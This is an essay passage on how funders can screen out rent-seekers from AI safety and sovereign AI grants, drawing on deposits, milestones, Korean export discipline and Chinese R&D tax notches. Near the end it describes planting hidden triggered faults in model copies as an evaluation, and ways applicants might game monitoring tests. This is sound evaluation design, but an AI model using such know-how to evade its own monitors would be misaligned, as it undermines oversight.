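Nobody has measured these rates for AI funding. A ministry could estimate them by reviewing its past awards and recording which signs were present in the ones that failed, although the estimates would be rough if it had made only a few dozen awards. The rates would also change once applicants learned of the list. Consistent statements are easy to produce, so a firm that knows officials compare them will hire someone to make them match. If that reduced the share of bad requests with the sign from 70 percent to 30 percent,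 while the share of good requests with it stayed at 20 percent, a request with the sign would be bad only half the time. A careless developer would find it much harder to imitate a record of publishing unfavorable test results, because it would have to publish its own.

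## Grant terms that a rent-seeker would refuse

A ministry can write grant terms that are worth accepting only for a firm that will do the work, instead of waiting to judge the firm by its conduct. Economists call this screening. It relies on the same difference in costs as a costly signal, but the funder moves first. In its explanation of that year's economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) described screening as a way for the less informed side to learn from the contracts people choose.

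*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) describes the classic case. Customers know how accident-prone they are, but insurers do not. If an insurer priced full cover for careful customers, accident-prone customers would buy it too and the insurer would lose money. Insurers can instead offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one. Accident-prone customers choose full cover because they expect to need it, while careful customers accept partial cover for the lower price.

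This arrangement leaves careful customers with less insurance than they would like, and the accident-prone are no better off. Grant terms have the same drawback, because any term that keeps rent-seekers out also burdens the firms the ministry wants to fund.

### A grant with a deposit

Suppose a grant pays 100. A genuine applicant would spend 60 on real safety work, and a rent-seeker would spend 10 on an imitation of it, such as a report that presents old filters as new research. If the ministry pays on signing, the genuine applicant gains 40 and the rent-seeker gains 90, so both apply.

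Now suppose the ministry pays only after an independent evaluator has passed the result, and that the look-alike passes 30 percent of the time. The rent-seeker expects to collect 30 and spends 10, so it still gains 20 by applying. The ministry therefore also asks for a deposit, which the applicant loses if the work fails:

rent-seeker's expected gain = 0.3 × 100 − 10 − 0.7 × deposit = 20 − 0.7 × deposit

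Any deposit above about 29 makes this negative. A genuine applicant that passes 90 percent of the time loses the deposit only one time in ten, so with a deposit of 29 it can still expect to gain

0.9 × 100 − 60 − 0.1 × 29 ≈ 27

The same deposit costs the rent-seeker about 20 on average and the genuine applicant about 3. The scheme doesn't require anyone to judge applicants' sincerity, but it does depend on someone judging their work accurately.

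| Chance that the look-alike passes | Deposit needed to keep the rent-seeker out | Genuine applicant's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 30 |
| 30% | 29 | 27 |
| 50% | 80 | 22 |
| 70% | 200 | 10 |
| 80% | 350 | −5 |

If the rent-seeker passes the test more than about 78 percent of the time, any deposit large enough to deter it also deters the genuine applicant. If it passes 10 percent of the time or less, the ministry needs no deposit. Spending on a better test will usually do more good than raising the deposit.

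The genuine applicant's chance of passing also matters. If an honest team passes only 65 percent of the time, because the research is risky or the evaluator makes mistakes, a deposit of 29 leaves it with an expected loss of about 5. Deposits therefore suit work that a competent team nearly always finishes, such as building a test facility.

Screening may also not be worthwhile. Suppose arranging the deposit costs each genuine applicant 5 in bank charges, and each rent-seeker takes 30 on average when there is no deposit. If fewer than one applicant in seven is a rent-seeker, the deposit costs more than it saves. Rothschild and Stiglitz found something similar in insurance, where separating accident-prone customers from the rest is not worthwhile if few customers are accident-prone. If a ministry dropped its deposits for this reason, the share of rent-seekers would probably rise once applicants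 heard about the change.

### Finding the smallest sufficient grant

With a deposit of 29, the genuine applicant still gets 27 more than it needs, which is a rent. The ministry would pay less if it knew what the work cost.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled this problem in 1986, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) explains. In their model, a government buys something from a firm and can see what the firm spent, but not how cheaply it could have done the work or how hard it tried. The government has to offer contracts that attract the firm, give it a reason to control costs, and lead it to choose the one meant for firms like itself.

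The ministry can solve this by offering a menu, such as a choice between a fixed price of 70 and repayment of audited costs. Suppose one laboratory can do the work for 60 if it is careful, and another cannot do it for less than 90. The first takes the fixed price and keeps 10, while the second chooses repayment because it would lose at least 20 at the fixed price. A fixed price of 90 alone would attract both but overpay the first by 30, and repayment alone would give neither a reason to economize. In the full model, the menu is a range of contracts under which the firm bears different shares of its costs.

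But a menu only sorts firms by cost. A rent-seeker could choose repayment and submit invoices for 90. Repeated grants cause another difficulty, which Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2014) calls the ratchet effect. A firm will not work as hard to keep costs down if it expects the ministry to use this year's low costs to cut next year's price. A funder that cannot commit itself for several rounds does better to offer weaker incentives and learn the costs gradually.

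Bidding is a simpler way to find the price. The ministry describes the work and funds the lowest bidder. Without a deposit, this favors the rent-seeker. If the ministry pays only for a pass, the rent-seeker breaks even on a grant of about 33, while the genuine applicant needs about 67. With a deposit of 29, the rent-seeker needs 101 and the genuine applicant only 70. Competition among genuine applicants would then push the grant down toward 70, saving about 30. In this example, any deposit above 15 makes the genuine applicant the lower bidder.

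The Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, an American broadband program, awarded subsidies to whichever company offered to serve an area for the least support. The regulator announced $9.2 billion in awards, but only slightly over $6 billion survived its review of the winners, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Concludes Review of Rural Digital Opportunity Applications with More Defaults*. Critics quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *What Happens to the Estimated $2.8 Billion in RDOF Defaults?* complained that capable local providers had lost to low bidders who later defaulted. The program's safeguards take effect after the auction has eliminated rival bidders. According to USAC's *Rural Digital Opportunity Fund*, each winner must supply a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay, and inspectors check a sample of the locations the winner says it has connected.

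The European Hydrogen Bank, which pays producers a fixed premium for each kilogram of renewable hydrogen, asked winners of its second auction for a bank guarantee that they would complete their plants. Argus Media's *Seven projects drop out of EU H2 Bank negotiations* reports that seven of the 15 winners, which had won 1.88 of the 2.33 gigawatts awarded, either left or could not supply the guarantee. The seven had bid 20 to 60 euro cents a kilogram, and projects on the reserve list had bid 64 cents to €1.22, according to S&P Global. A Commission official quoted in Balkan Green Energy News' *Projects for most of EU hydrogen auction capacity cancel their grants* (2025) said the guarantee was working as expected "in weeding out companies that have bid too low".

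The bids fit that explanation, but the Commission then invited ten reserve projects and only two signed, so the terms also put off firms that had bid higher. S&P Global reports that six projects eventually signed, for €271 million of a €1.2 billion budget. Firms that left blamed inflexible rules and an uncertain market, while the industry association Hydrogen Europe blames the 8 percent guarantee and uncertain demand. A guarantee cannot distinguish a bidder that never intended to build from one whose customers disappeared, but it did keep the program from tying up money in projects that nobody was ready to build.

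In the worked example, a deposit of 8 would deter the rent-seeker only if the look-alike passed less than one time in six. Hydrogen probably meets that standard, because the EU pays by the kilogram, and hydrogen output is hard to fake. The Commission has kept the guarantee for its third auction. Winners must arrange financing within two and a half years of signing and start operating within five, according to H2Tech's *EU awards over 1 billion to European hydrogen projects* (2026).

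### What the other terms test

*Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) collects cases of governments that attached conditions to support for firms. The cases help show what each kind of term can and cannot reveal, although Mazzucato and Rodrik did not choose them at random or set out to measure the effects of the conditions.

**Milestones.** Suppose the ministry splits the grant into two payments of 50, each after its own test, and applicants spend half their budget before each test and stop if they fail. A rent-seeker with a 30 percent chance of passing each test has only a 9 percent chance of passing both. Its expected gain falls from 20 to 13, and the deposit needed to keep it out falls from 29 to about 14. The genuine applicant's expected gain before any deposit falls only from 30 to 28.5.

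The first test has to be as hard as the second. If the first milestone is hiring staff or signing a lease, the rent-seeker is certain to get the first 50, and its expected gain rises to 55. ARPA-E, the American agency for risky energy research, sets technical and commercial targets for each project, pays in phases and can withdraw money from projects that fall behind. One of its programs asked for ways to store electricity at $100 per kilowatt-hour, which an outsider can check. Meeting milestones does not show that a firm needed the money. Large firms took Britain's regional grants without expanding, even though the grants came in installments tied to targets for jobs or investment.

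**Publication and outside access.** A look-alike is less likely to pass when more people examine the work. If publishing the results and letting outsiders test the system cut its chance of passing from 30 to 15 percent, the deposit needed would fall from 29 to about 6. Publication also produces the spillover that justified the grant. A genuine developer may still have a good reason to refuse, because a detailed account of how to break a model's safeguards would help attackers. The ministry can then ask the developer to give a government laboratory access instead. Israel's Magnet program, which funds joint research by companies and universities, has a related rule that members must offer the resulting products to any interested local party without charging monopoly prices.

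**Profit sharing.** Israel's innovation agency pays up to half the cost of a research project. If the product sells, the firm pays royalties, starting at 3 percent of sales, until it has returned the grant with interest. A firm that is sure its product will sell gets only a loan, while a firm with a doubtful project also gets insurance against failure. The royalties test whether the project needed help, but they do not detect a look-alike, which never earns anything and so never repays. They also do little for safety work that nobody will buy. Israel waives the royalties for some very large companies, which removes the test for the firms whose need is most doubtful.

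The American CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidizes chip factories and requires recipients with large projects to pay the government a share of returns far above a set threshold. If the threshold comes from the firm's own forecast, a firm that understates its expected profits to look needy will have to hand over more of them later. That gives it a reason to forecast honestly, which a plain grant does not.

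**Matching funds.** Requiring a firm to pay part of the cost shows whether it values the result, but for safety work this can select the wrong projects. If real safety work costs 60 and the ministry pays 30, a developer that earns nothing from the work loses 30 and refuses. A developer whose work also improves a product it sells accepts, though it needs the money least. The rent-seeker also accepts if it can spend 10 and report 60, perhaps by counting the time of staff it already employs. Matching makes more sense for a sovereign cloud service, because the owner expects to sell it.

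Mazzucato and Rodrik's taxonomy classifies conditions by the behavior they target, whether they are fixed or negotiable, how they share risks and rewards, and whether anyone measures compliance. The targeted behaviors are access to the results, the direction of the firm's work, profit sharing and the reinvestment of profits. The table shows one way to fit the terms above into the taxonomy.

| Term | Claim it tests | Place in the taxonomy |
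|---|---|---|
| Deposit or guarantee | "We will deliver" | Risk sharing: the firm bears part of the loss |
| Milestones | "We are on schedule" | Measured performance |
| Publication and outside access | "The results are real" | Access, with outsiders doing some of the monitoring |
| Profit sharing | "This would not pay for itself" | Profit sharing, and so a division of the rewards |
| Matching funds | "We value this work" | Risk sharing: the firm pays part of the cost |
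| Bidding | "We need this much" | Negotiable: the firm proposes the size of its own subsidy |

Grant terms are much better at screening out rent-seekers when they are fixed, because a rent-seeker that expects to negotiate its deposit away after winning will apply anyway. In ScotWind, Scotland's program for leasing seabed to wind farms, developers state how much they will spend on their supply chains and can later revise the figure with the public landlord's approval. They lose the final lease if they spend less than 25 percent of their final commitment. A developer that promises four times what it intends to spend faces lesser penalties but can still keep its lease.

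Research plans do need to change, however. Schmitz, in *Industrial Policy Conditionality*, argues that the less certain a technology is, the less a government should specify success in advance and the more it should rely on milestones and later evaluation. An AI grant could let the firm change its methods but not the deposit, the test or who runs the test.

### Firms without cash

A large company that can borrow at 5 percent pays about 5 to tie up a deposit of 29 for three years. A start-up that borrows at 30 percent, if anyone will lend to it, pays about 35, more than the 27 it could expect to gain, so it would refuse the grant even though it could do the work. This is a serious defect, because the Italian and British evaluations found that small firms were the ones that did more when they received public money.

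A performance bond can help. The contractor pays a fee to a surety company, which covers the loss if the contractor fails to deliver. *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2022) used changes in the contract size above which the law requires bonds to estimate their effect on American government construction contracts from 2005 to 2015. Bonds reduced delays by 10.5 percent and extra costs by 3.7 percent, and after paying for the bonds the government saved about 4 percent of its construction budget. The evidence suggests this was partly because the surety companies chose contractors carefully and monitored them. Sureties have decades of experience with builders, though, and might turn away a two-year-old AI laboratory.

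A loan that the state forgives on success both funds the work and tests the result. KfW, Germany's state development bank, lent money for energy-efficient buildings at 0.75 percent interest and canceled part of the debt once the finished building earned its certificate. By 2020 it canceled up to 40 percent for the best renovations. An AI start-up with no assets is a riskier borrower than a building owner. If its look-alike fails and the company closes, nobody repays the loan, so the ministry would have to release the money in stages.

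Paperwork can also keep out the applicants that a screen should let through. Schmitz describes the EU's Important Projects of Common European Interest, large subsidized ventures in fields such as batteries, microchips and cloud computing, where approval has often taken four to five years. Firms have to document their funding gaps and expected returns in detail, which favors those with the staff to do it. A large rent-seeker with a grants department can complete a 300-page application more easily than a small genuine laboratory can.

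### Work that nobody can measure

Tying money to a test draws effort away from work the test doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of schoolteachers, who will teach basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing if their pay depends on pupils' scores in basic skills. In their model, the harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even if some of the work can be measured well.

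Suppose a funded team divides 100 days between running agreed tests on a model and looking for dangers nobody has thought of. Both kinds of work are essential, so let the total value be the square root of the days spent on one multiplied by the days spent on the other. An even split gives √(50 × 50) = 50. If the grant rewards only the agreed tests and the team spends 90 days on them and 10 on looking for new dangers, the value falls to √(90 × 10) = 30, while the number of completed tests nearly doubles.

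Fixed pay protects work that nobody can measure, but only if people will do a reasonable amount without a bonus. It conflicts with screening because a rent-seeker would take the pay and do nothing.

Two results from the same paper suggest ways to reduce the conflict. First, an employer should put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs, with stronger incentives for the easily measured ones. A ministry could buy security work and standard testing from companies on strict terms, and pay for exploratory alignment research through fixed grants to universities and small groups, whose researchers have fewer products to divert the money to. Second, an employer should restrict outside activities most tightly when the main work is hard to measure. The ministry could require a developer that receives a fixed grant to keep the funded team off its commercial models until the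 grant ends, since the ministry can check who worked on what more easily than how much effort they made.

### Accidents that never happen

A further problem with safety work is that its main benefit is the absence of an accident. Suppose real work would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2 percent a year to 1 percent. Over five years, a developer that did the work would have about a 95 percent chance of avoiding an accident, and one that did nothing would have about a 90 percent chance. If the ministry counted five years without an accident as a pass, it would need a deposit of about 800 to keep the rent-seeker out, but a genuine applicant would refuse any deposit above about 700, so no deposit could separate them.

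The ministry therefore has to verify something closer to the work itself. For example:

| Purpose of the grant | What an evaluator can check | How an applicant might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Protect a model from theft | Whether hired attackers can reach its weights | Choose the attackers or limit what they may try |
| Monitor a model in use | How many staged incidents the monitor catches, and how quickly | Learn the schedule |
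| Discover a new safety method | Whether another team gets the same result on a model it chose | Report only the models on which the method works |
| Keep a service running without its foreign supplier | Whether it survives a cut connection | Prepare for the announced day and let the backup lapse afterward |

Planted faults can make such a test strong. An evaluator prepares ten copies of a model and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to train a hidden fault into it, such as giving dangerous instructions when it sees a certain phrase. The applicant must say which copies have the fault, and passes by getting at least eight right. An applicant who guesses passes 5.5 percent of the time, while one whose method is right 90 percent of the time on each copy passes about 93 percent of the time. At these odds the ministry needs no deposit, because a rent-seeker that spent 10 on a look-alike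 would expect to collect only 5.5 from a payment of 100.

The test's weakness is that planted faults may not resemble real ones. A fault that an evaluator trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and a team that knows which kind to expect can build a method that finds only that kind. The evaluator should change the kind of fault each round and keep it secret, which is much harder if the applicants help design the test.

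## What East Asian governments demanded in return for support

In the 1960s and 1970s, the governments of South Korea and Taiwan gave firms cheap credit and protection from imports, and the firms had to deliver results in exchange. The economist Alice Amsden called this arrangement reciprocal control. A firm that helps design its own test will usually pass it. The governments largely avoided this problem by judging firms on their exports, since foreign buyers had no reason to favor them.

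In *East Asia's Challenge* (1990), an article for general readers in The American Prospect, Amsden argued that East Asian governments did better than those in Latin America, Turkey and India because they disciplined business. Both groups lent at low interest rates and kept out imports, but the governments outside East Asia tended to give this support without demanding anything in return. Amsden based her view partly on almost ten years of research at small machine tool makers in Taiwan and more than thirty large Korean firms.

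Exports were a better measure of a firm's performance than home sales because home buyers often had no choice. Amsden wrote that South Korean roads had no foreign cars for 25 years, so a Korean carmaker's home sales mainly reflected the lack of alternatives. Customers abroad could buy a Japanese car instead. Amsden thought even modest export targets gave governments "unambiguous, transparent standards" for judging the firms they subsidized.

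### How the Korean program worked

*Industrial Policy in an Export-Propelled Economy* (Westphal, 1990) is an insider's account of South Korea's industrial policy. In the late 1950s, the country received foreign aid worth more than two-thirds of its imports. In 1960 its exports were about 3 percent of national product and consisted mostly of seaweed, ginseng, minerals and similar goods. Park Chung-hee took power in 1961, and over the next few years his government reorganized economic policy around exports.

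The Korean government began by making exports at least as profitable as home sales. Exporters and their Korean suppliers could import materials and machines without paying tariffs. State-controlled banks lent exporters working capital in proportion to their exports. In the late 1960s, exporters paid 6 percent interest on these loans, while ordinary bank customers paid 25 to 30 percent.

The Korean government was also holding exporters back by keeping the currency about 9 percent overvalued, so they received fewer won for every dollar they earned. Westphal estimates that the extra subsidies in 1968 were worth a little over 8 percent of exports, which roughly canceled this handicap. Together, all these policies left industries that already exported within 1 percent of where free trade would have put them. Most of the general export support was therefore compensation and contained little rent.

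The government then set quarterly export targets by product, market and firm. Officials negotiated the targets with the firms, which often exceeded them. An "export situation room" next to the minister's office was laid out so that staff could spot a likely shortfall at a glance. The staff spoke to the big exporters almost daily, and if customs officers were holding up a shipment of parts, the minister might step in. Once a month the president chaired a meeting of ministers, bankers and successful exporters, large and small, to review progress.

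The best exporters won national awards, easier credit and gentler treatment from the tax authorities, who had wide discretion over how much a firm owed. The government rewarded unusual effort as well as size, and firms that made no effort risked losing favors in other parts of their business. Officials' discretion made this threat effective, but a modern ministry could not copy the approach, because lenient tax audits offered as a prize are themselves a rent.

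New industries got more support and stricter terms. The government would typically pick a firm to build a large plant, give it a temporary monopoly, and block competing imports so that it could charge high prices at home. It then insisted that the firm sell a rapidly growing share of its output at world prices. Suppose a firm can charge 130 at home but only 90 abroad, and each unit costs 100 to make. If it exports a share s of its output, its average profit per unit is

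130 × (1 − s) + 90 × s − 100 = 30 − 40 × s

At an export share of 25 percent, the firm earns 20 a unit. At 75 percent it earns nothing, and beyond that it loses money at its current costs. If it cuts its costs to 80 a unit, it earns 20 a unit even at 75 percent. The ministry doesn't need to know the firm's costs for this to work. It only has to keep raising the required export share and refuse to raise the protected price. Korean customers paid for the arrangement through the protected price of 130.

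Export figures alone could mislead, because a firm with a protected home market can sell abroad at a loss and make up the difference at home. Westphal writes that Korean officials understood this and also tracked the size of each industry's subsidies, the gap between home and world prices, and the quality of the goods. They changed their plans when the evidence was unfavorable, putting off the country's first integrated steel mill several times in the 1960s and cutting export targets for cars more than once in the 1970s.

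It is harder to establish how often the government punished failure. Westphal says that it "sometimes" used its discretion to impose costs on firms, and Amsden that it generally punished poor performers, but neither essay counts the cases. The clearest examples are bankruptcies. When some firms with state-guaranteed debts failed, including a large maker of diesel engines, the government took them over from their owners, restructured them quickly and typically sold them to new private owners. This is a useful model for a state that guarantees loans for a data center, because it lets the owner fail without the country losing the machines.

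### Taiwan

Taiwan also nationalized its banks and pushed firms to export, but it had fewer giant private companies to bargain with. In Korea the government encouraged the growth of conglomerates such as Samsung, Hyundai and Daewoo. Amsden notes that large state enterprises played that part in Taiwan and accounted for more than half of manufacturing value added early in its industrialization. Small private firms did much of the rest, and a ministry can't negotiate quarterly targets with thousands of workshops as it can with thirty conglomerates.

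Taiwan therefore relied more on general incentives for exporters and on its control of imports. Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990) describes how officials could protect a domestic supplier, then threaten to allow imports if its prices or quality fell too far behind those of foreign goods. Domestic customers did much of the monitoring, since a factory that had to buy bad local steel had good reason to complain. Officials needed only to compare the local price with the foreign one.

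This method suits sovereign AI quite well. A ministry that favors a domestic cloud service could promise to let its departments return to a foreign one if the domestic service costs over, say, 15 percent more or fails agreed tests. The departments would report problems, so the ministry would need no new inspectors. The method fails if the ministry has let the foreign option lapse.

State ownership also changes who gets the rent. If a state steel company makes an excessive profit, the money goes back to the treasury, whereas a private company keeps it. But a state company can still waste money, for example by overstaffing, and a government may find it harder to close its own company than to stop funding a private one.

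### The heavy industry drive, 1973–1979

Until 1973, the Korean government offered most of its incentives to any exporter. That year it began the Heavy and Chemical Industry drive, which favored six sectors: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The government's motive was close to what governments now call sovereignty. President Richard Nixon had announced in 1969 that the United States would stop providing direct military support to its Asian allies, and Korea had no arms industry of its own. Planners chose steel and electronics partly because they were needed to make weapons.

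In 1969 the World Bank helped to block an early steel project on the ground that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". Korea built the mill anyway, as a state company, and in 1990 Westphal reported that most observers considered it one of the most efficient in the world. The World Bank, like foreign steel buyers, was an impartial outsider, but it had only a forecast to judge, whereas the buyers could judge the steel. Officials who want outsiders to assess AI projects should consider whether those outsiders will be judging forecasts or results.

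In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) compared the favored industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the policy the two groups would have kept growing at the same rate. For example, if both groups' output started at 100, and the unfavored industries reached 200 while the favored ones reached 400, the policy's estimated effect would be to double output. The assumption is plausible because the groups grew at the same rate before 1973, and because outside events started and ended the drive, which began after Nixon's announcement and stopped after Park's assassination in 1979.

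Lane estimates that the policy raised output in the favored industries by about 128 percent relative to the others. A second dataset, which has broader categories but goes back further, gives about 77 percent. Output per worker rose by about 17 percent, prices fell by almost 10 percent relative to other industries, and the chance that Korea became a stronger-than-average exporter of a favored product rose by about 11 percentage points. The gains lasted after the support ended, when the export gains were largest. Industries that bought inputs from the favored ones also grew faster. The result held when Lane extended the comparison to other countries to check whether heavy industry was booming everywhere. Lane does not estimate what the drive cost.

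*The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) traces Korean government support to individual firms. The government's main tool was permission to borrow abroad with a state guarantee, and firms that received it had to file their loan contracts, which Choi and Levchenko copied from the national archives. Between 1973 and 1979, manufacturers signed 369 contracts worth $18.7 billion in 2015 dollars, or about 17 percent of Korea's 1972 national product. Only about 9 percent of the firms in the data ever had such a contract. Borrowers paid about 9 percent interest in dollars, or roughly 1 percent after American inflation, while lenders in Korea's unofficial market charged 30 to 40 percent.

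In the 2022 version of the paper, Choi and Levchenko estimated that doubling a firm's subsidized credit added 39 percentage points to its sales growth between 1982 and 2009, or about 1.2 points a year. They compared favored and unfavored sectors inside the regions where the government built industrial parks, and then outside them, to separate the effect of the loans from the effect of location. Recipients became more productive and exported more, and they didn't charge higher markups in the long run, so market power probably doesn't fully explain their growth.

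Their estimate of the national gain is less reliable. It comes from a model in which firms learn by producing but cannot borrow enough to produce at the right scale. The 2022 version concluded that Koreans would have been 13 to 21 percent worse off without the drive. The current version, published in a journal in 2025, puts the loss at 3 to 4 percent. Both versions find a gain, but an estimate that falls by three-quarters between drafts depends heavily on the model, so an official should trust the firm-level results more.

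*The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy* (Kim, Lee and Shin, 2021) gives the least favorable assessment of the three. It uses survey records of individual factories to compare favored industries in favored provinces with unfavored industries elsewhere. Factories in the first group became more productive, but industry-wide productivity rose no faster than in the second group because so much of the new investment went to the wrong factories.

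Suppose an industry has two factories. One makes 10 units from each unit of resources and the other makes 5. The better one has 80 percent of the resources, so the industry averages 9. Both factories then improve by a fifth, to 12 and 6, but cheap loans help the weaker one expand until it has half of the resources, so the average is still 9.

Kim and colleagues calculate that productivity in the favored industries would have been about 40 percent higher in 1980 if misallocation there had changed only as it did in other industries. Between 1968 and 1978, the top tenth of plants increased their share of value added in the favored industries from 65 to 93 percent, while the top tenth's share in other industries stayed around 82 percent. New plants accounted for most of the misallocation. It eased after 1979, when the next government cut the support and forced some firms to merge, but it did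 not return to its earlier level.

### Why all three studies can be right

| Study | What it compares | Main result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | Favored and unfavored industries | Output and output per worker rose faster | Cost of the support |
| Choi and Levchenko | Firms with more and less subsidized credit | Recipients grew faster for decades | Whether other firms would have used the loans better |
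| Kim and colleagues | Factories in favored and unfavored industries and regions | Factories improved but whole industries did not improve faster | Full costs and benefits |

The results differ partly because the studies measured productivity in different ways. Lane's 17 percent figure is for output per worker, which rises when workers get more machines, even if nobody uses the machines any better. That fits with the extra capital that Kim and colleagues also found. Kim and colleagues used a stricter measure, what factories produced from labor and capital together. On that measure, Lane found only a gentle rise for the favored industries, which became clear after 1979.

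The two findings also concern different periods. Kim and colleagues measured the damage around 1980, just after the heaviest spending, whereas most of the gain that Choi and Levchenko found came in later decades, as firms learned. A loan can also help the firm that receives it while a better firm goes without, so the recipients that Choi and Levchenko studied could have grown for thirty years in the industries that Kim and colleagues found to be inefficient.

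Taken together, the three suggest that the drive probably did more good than harm, but also paid out large rents. Kim and colleagues say it would have worked better without the rise in misallocation, but they don't call it a failure. They calculate that favored industries became much more important suppliers to the rest of the economy, and that this change accounted for more than a third of manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1970s.

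None of the three isolates the effect of the conditions, however. They compare industries and firms that got more support with those that got less, and the government set export targets for both groups. The case that discipline made the difference still rests on the contrast between Korea and countries that gave similar subsidies without it. That is reasonable evidence, but Korea differed from India and Turkey in many other ways, including its politics. Westphal believes selective support worked in Korea but thinks it has generally held back development elsewhere, and is very doubtful that other countries could copy Korea.

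### What the skeptics say

Lane cites Anne Krueger, whose study of import licenses gave rent-seeking its name, among the economists who doubt that industrial policy did much for East Asia. Her work on licenses explains why it is dangerous for a state to hand out cheap loans. The average foreign loan in Choi and Levchenko's data was about $51 million. Borrowing that at 9 percent instead of 30 would save a firm almost $11 million in the first year, if exchange rates held steady, so a firm could sensibly spend a good part of the saving on winning the loan. The near-neutral export incentives of the 1960s also support Krueger's doubts, because Korea grew quickly while most of its exporters faced conditions close to free trade.

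According to Lane's summary, Marcus Noland and Howard Pack found little connection between the industries that East Asian governments favored and growth. Pack also found that the favored industries had weak links to the rest of the economy, which undercuts the argument that supporting them had wider benefits. Lane's finding that the favored industries' customers grew faster counts against Pack's. Most of the older studies also had no credible way to tell what would have happened without the support.

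Newer work has also raised doubts. In the *Journal of Political Economy*, Dominick Bartelme, Arnaud Costinot and two colleagues tested whether the standard argument, that some industries become more productive as they grow, can account for the successes of industrial policy. MIT's *Miracle, or marginal gain?* reports their answer as "no, we don't think it can." A government could still gain from a well-chosen subsidy, but the gain is likely to be smaller than the word "miracle" suggests.

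The political scientist David Kang objects instead that Korean conglomerates won credit through political ties and payments as well as performance. Amsden acknowledged "pervasive corruption" around subsidies and said that no firm could become big without loyally supporting the government, but she held that discipline still worked. Kim and colleagues mention that Park favored Chung Ju-yung, the head of Hyundai, with contracts for bridges, dams and roads, and that Hyundai's construction business paid for its car business until the cars could compete. They suspect that such favors contributed to the misallocation, but they could not test this because their records don't show which conglomerate owned which factory.

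Both accounts could be true if political ties decided which firms received support and exports decided how the government treated them afterward. Even a loyal company could then lose its loans if it failed to export. Export discipline would have been useful, but it would have applied only to firms that politics had already chosen. This is consistent with the finding that the biggest new plants were often not the most productive.

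The conglomerates were not all propped up by favors, though. *Superstars or Supervillains?* (Choi, Levchenko and colleagues, 2026) studied Korea's largest firms from 1972 to 2011. According to the summary on VoxDev, the top three firms were on average about 2.3 times as productive as others in their sector in 1972 and 8.8 times in 2011, a lead that firms living on favors would not normally build. Large heavy-industry firms did get cheaper capital than others during the drive, but such advantages for the top three show no obvious trend over the long run.

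### How firms met the conditions in China

Chinese programs show what happens when the condition depends on what firms report about themselves. From 2008, China offered a large tax cut to firms that spent more than a set share of their sales on research, with the share depending on the firm's size. Economists call this kind of threshold a notch, because a tiny change in spending can sharply change a firm's tax bill.

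Suppose a firm's tax rate falls from 25 to 15 percent when its research spending reaches 3 percent of sales. A firm with sales of 1,000, profits of 100 and research spending of 20 would need 10 more to qualify.

| | No change | Spend 10 more on research | Relabel 10 of office costs as research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported research | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Profit before tax | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Tax | 25 | 13.5 | 15 |
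| Profit after tax | 75 | 76.5 | 85 |
| Extra research | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The honest firm gains 1.5 plus whatever the research eventually earns, while the firm that relabels gains 10 at once. The tax office loses a similar amount either way, and both firms report the same research spending in their accounts.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records to estimate that firms' relabeling of other spending as research accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research. In an earlier summary, Chen and colleagues (2017) identified administrative costs as one source of the relabeled spending. The remaining research was real, and doubling it would raise a firm's productivity by about 9 percent.

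They did not conclude that China should scrap the program, because modest benefits to other firms would be enough to justify it. They also found that a threshold works better than an ordinary tax credit where relabeling is common. One likely reason is that a credit pays for every extra yuan a firm relabels, whereas a threshold gives the firm no reason to relabel more once it qualifies. A firm that does hardly any research would have to relabel so much to qualify that it might not bother, or might worry about an audit.

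A government that gives a tax break for AI safety spending should expect firms to relabel ordinary product work as safety work. This would probably happen on a larger scale than the relabeling of office costs as research, because safety work is harder to tell from product work than research is from office costs.

China's support for shipbuilding in the 2000s aimed to make the country the world's largest shipbuilder. Progress toward that target was hard to fake because ships are easy to count. The economists Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Zahur modeled how shipyards around the world decide to open, invest, build and close. They found that the subsidies greatly increased Chinese investment and market share, but also left the industry with many small yards and a lot of idle capacity.

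Barwick and her colleagues concluded that a government that cared about market share could defend subsidizing production and investment, but that paying firms to enter the industry was a waste. Suppose a state can give a new shipyard 50 for opening or 5 for each ship it delivers. A yard that never finishes a ship gets 50 under the first rule and nothing under the second. A yard that delivers ten ships gets 50 either way, so only yards that deliver fewer than ten prefer the first rule.

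They also found that the money would have done less damage if the government had directed it to more productive yards and spent more of it in slumps. In a boom, weak yards can find customers, and all yards compete for the same steel and welders. Governments that fund AI data centers while builders wait two years for transformers are spending in a boom. The finding about subsidized entry also applies to sovereign AI funds. A fund that pays several firms to become national model developers is subsidizing entry, and it may end up with several small laboratories that each have too few chips to train anything useful.

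### What could play the part of exports

Exports worked as a test because the buyers were outsiders spending their own money, and because a firm could not keep passing for long without improving. Officials could look for measures of safety and sovereignty with the same properties.

To test safety, a recipient could offer a standing reward to any outsider who gets past its safeguard. Suppose that beating a good safeguard takes 300 worth of work and beating an imitation takes 10. If the reward is 50, attacking the good one for the money makes no sense, while the firm with the imitation pays out repeatedly. Like foreign buyers, the attackers judge at their own expense and have no reason to be lenient. The firm could still cheat by writing narrow rules or rejecting valid claims, so the ministry would have to decide who gets paid. The reward would also reveal little about whether the safeguard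 could stop an attacker with a budget of 1,000, such as a foreign intelligence service.

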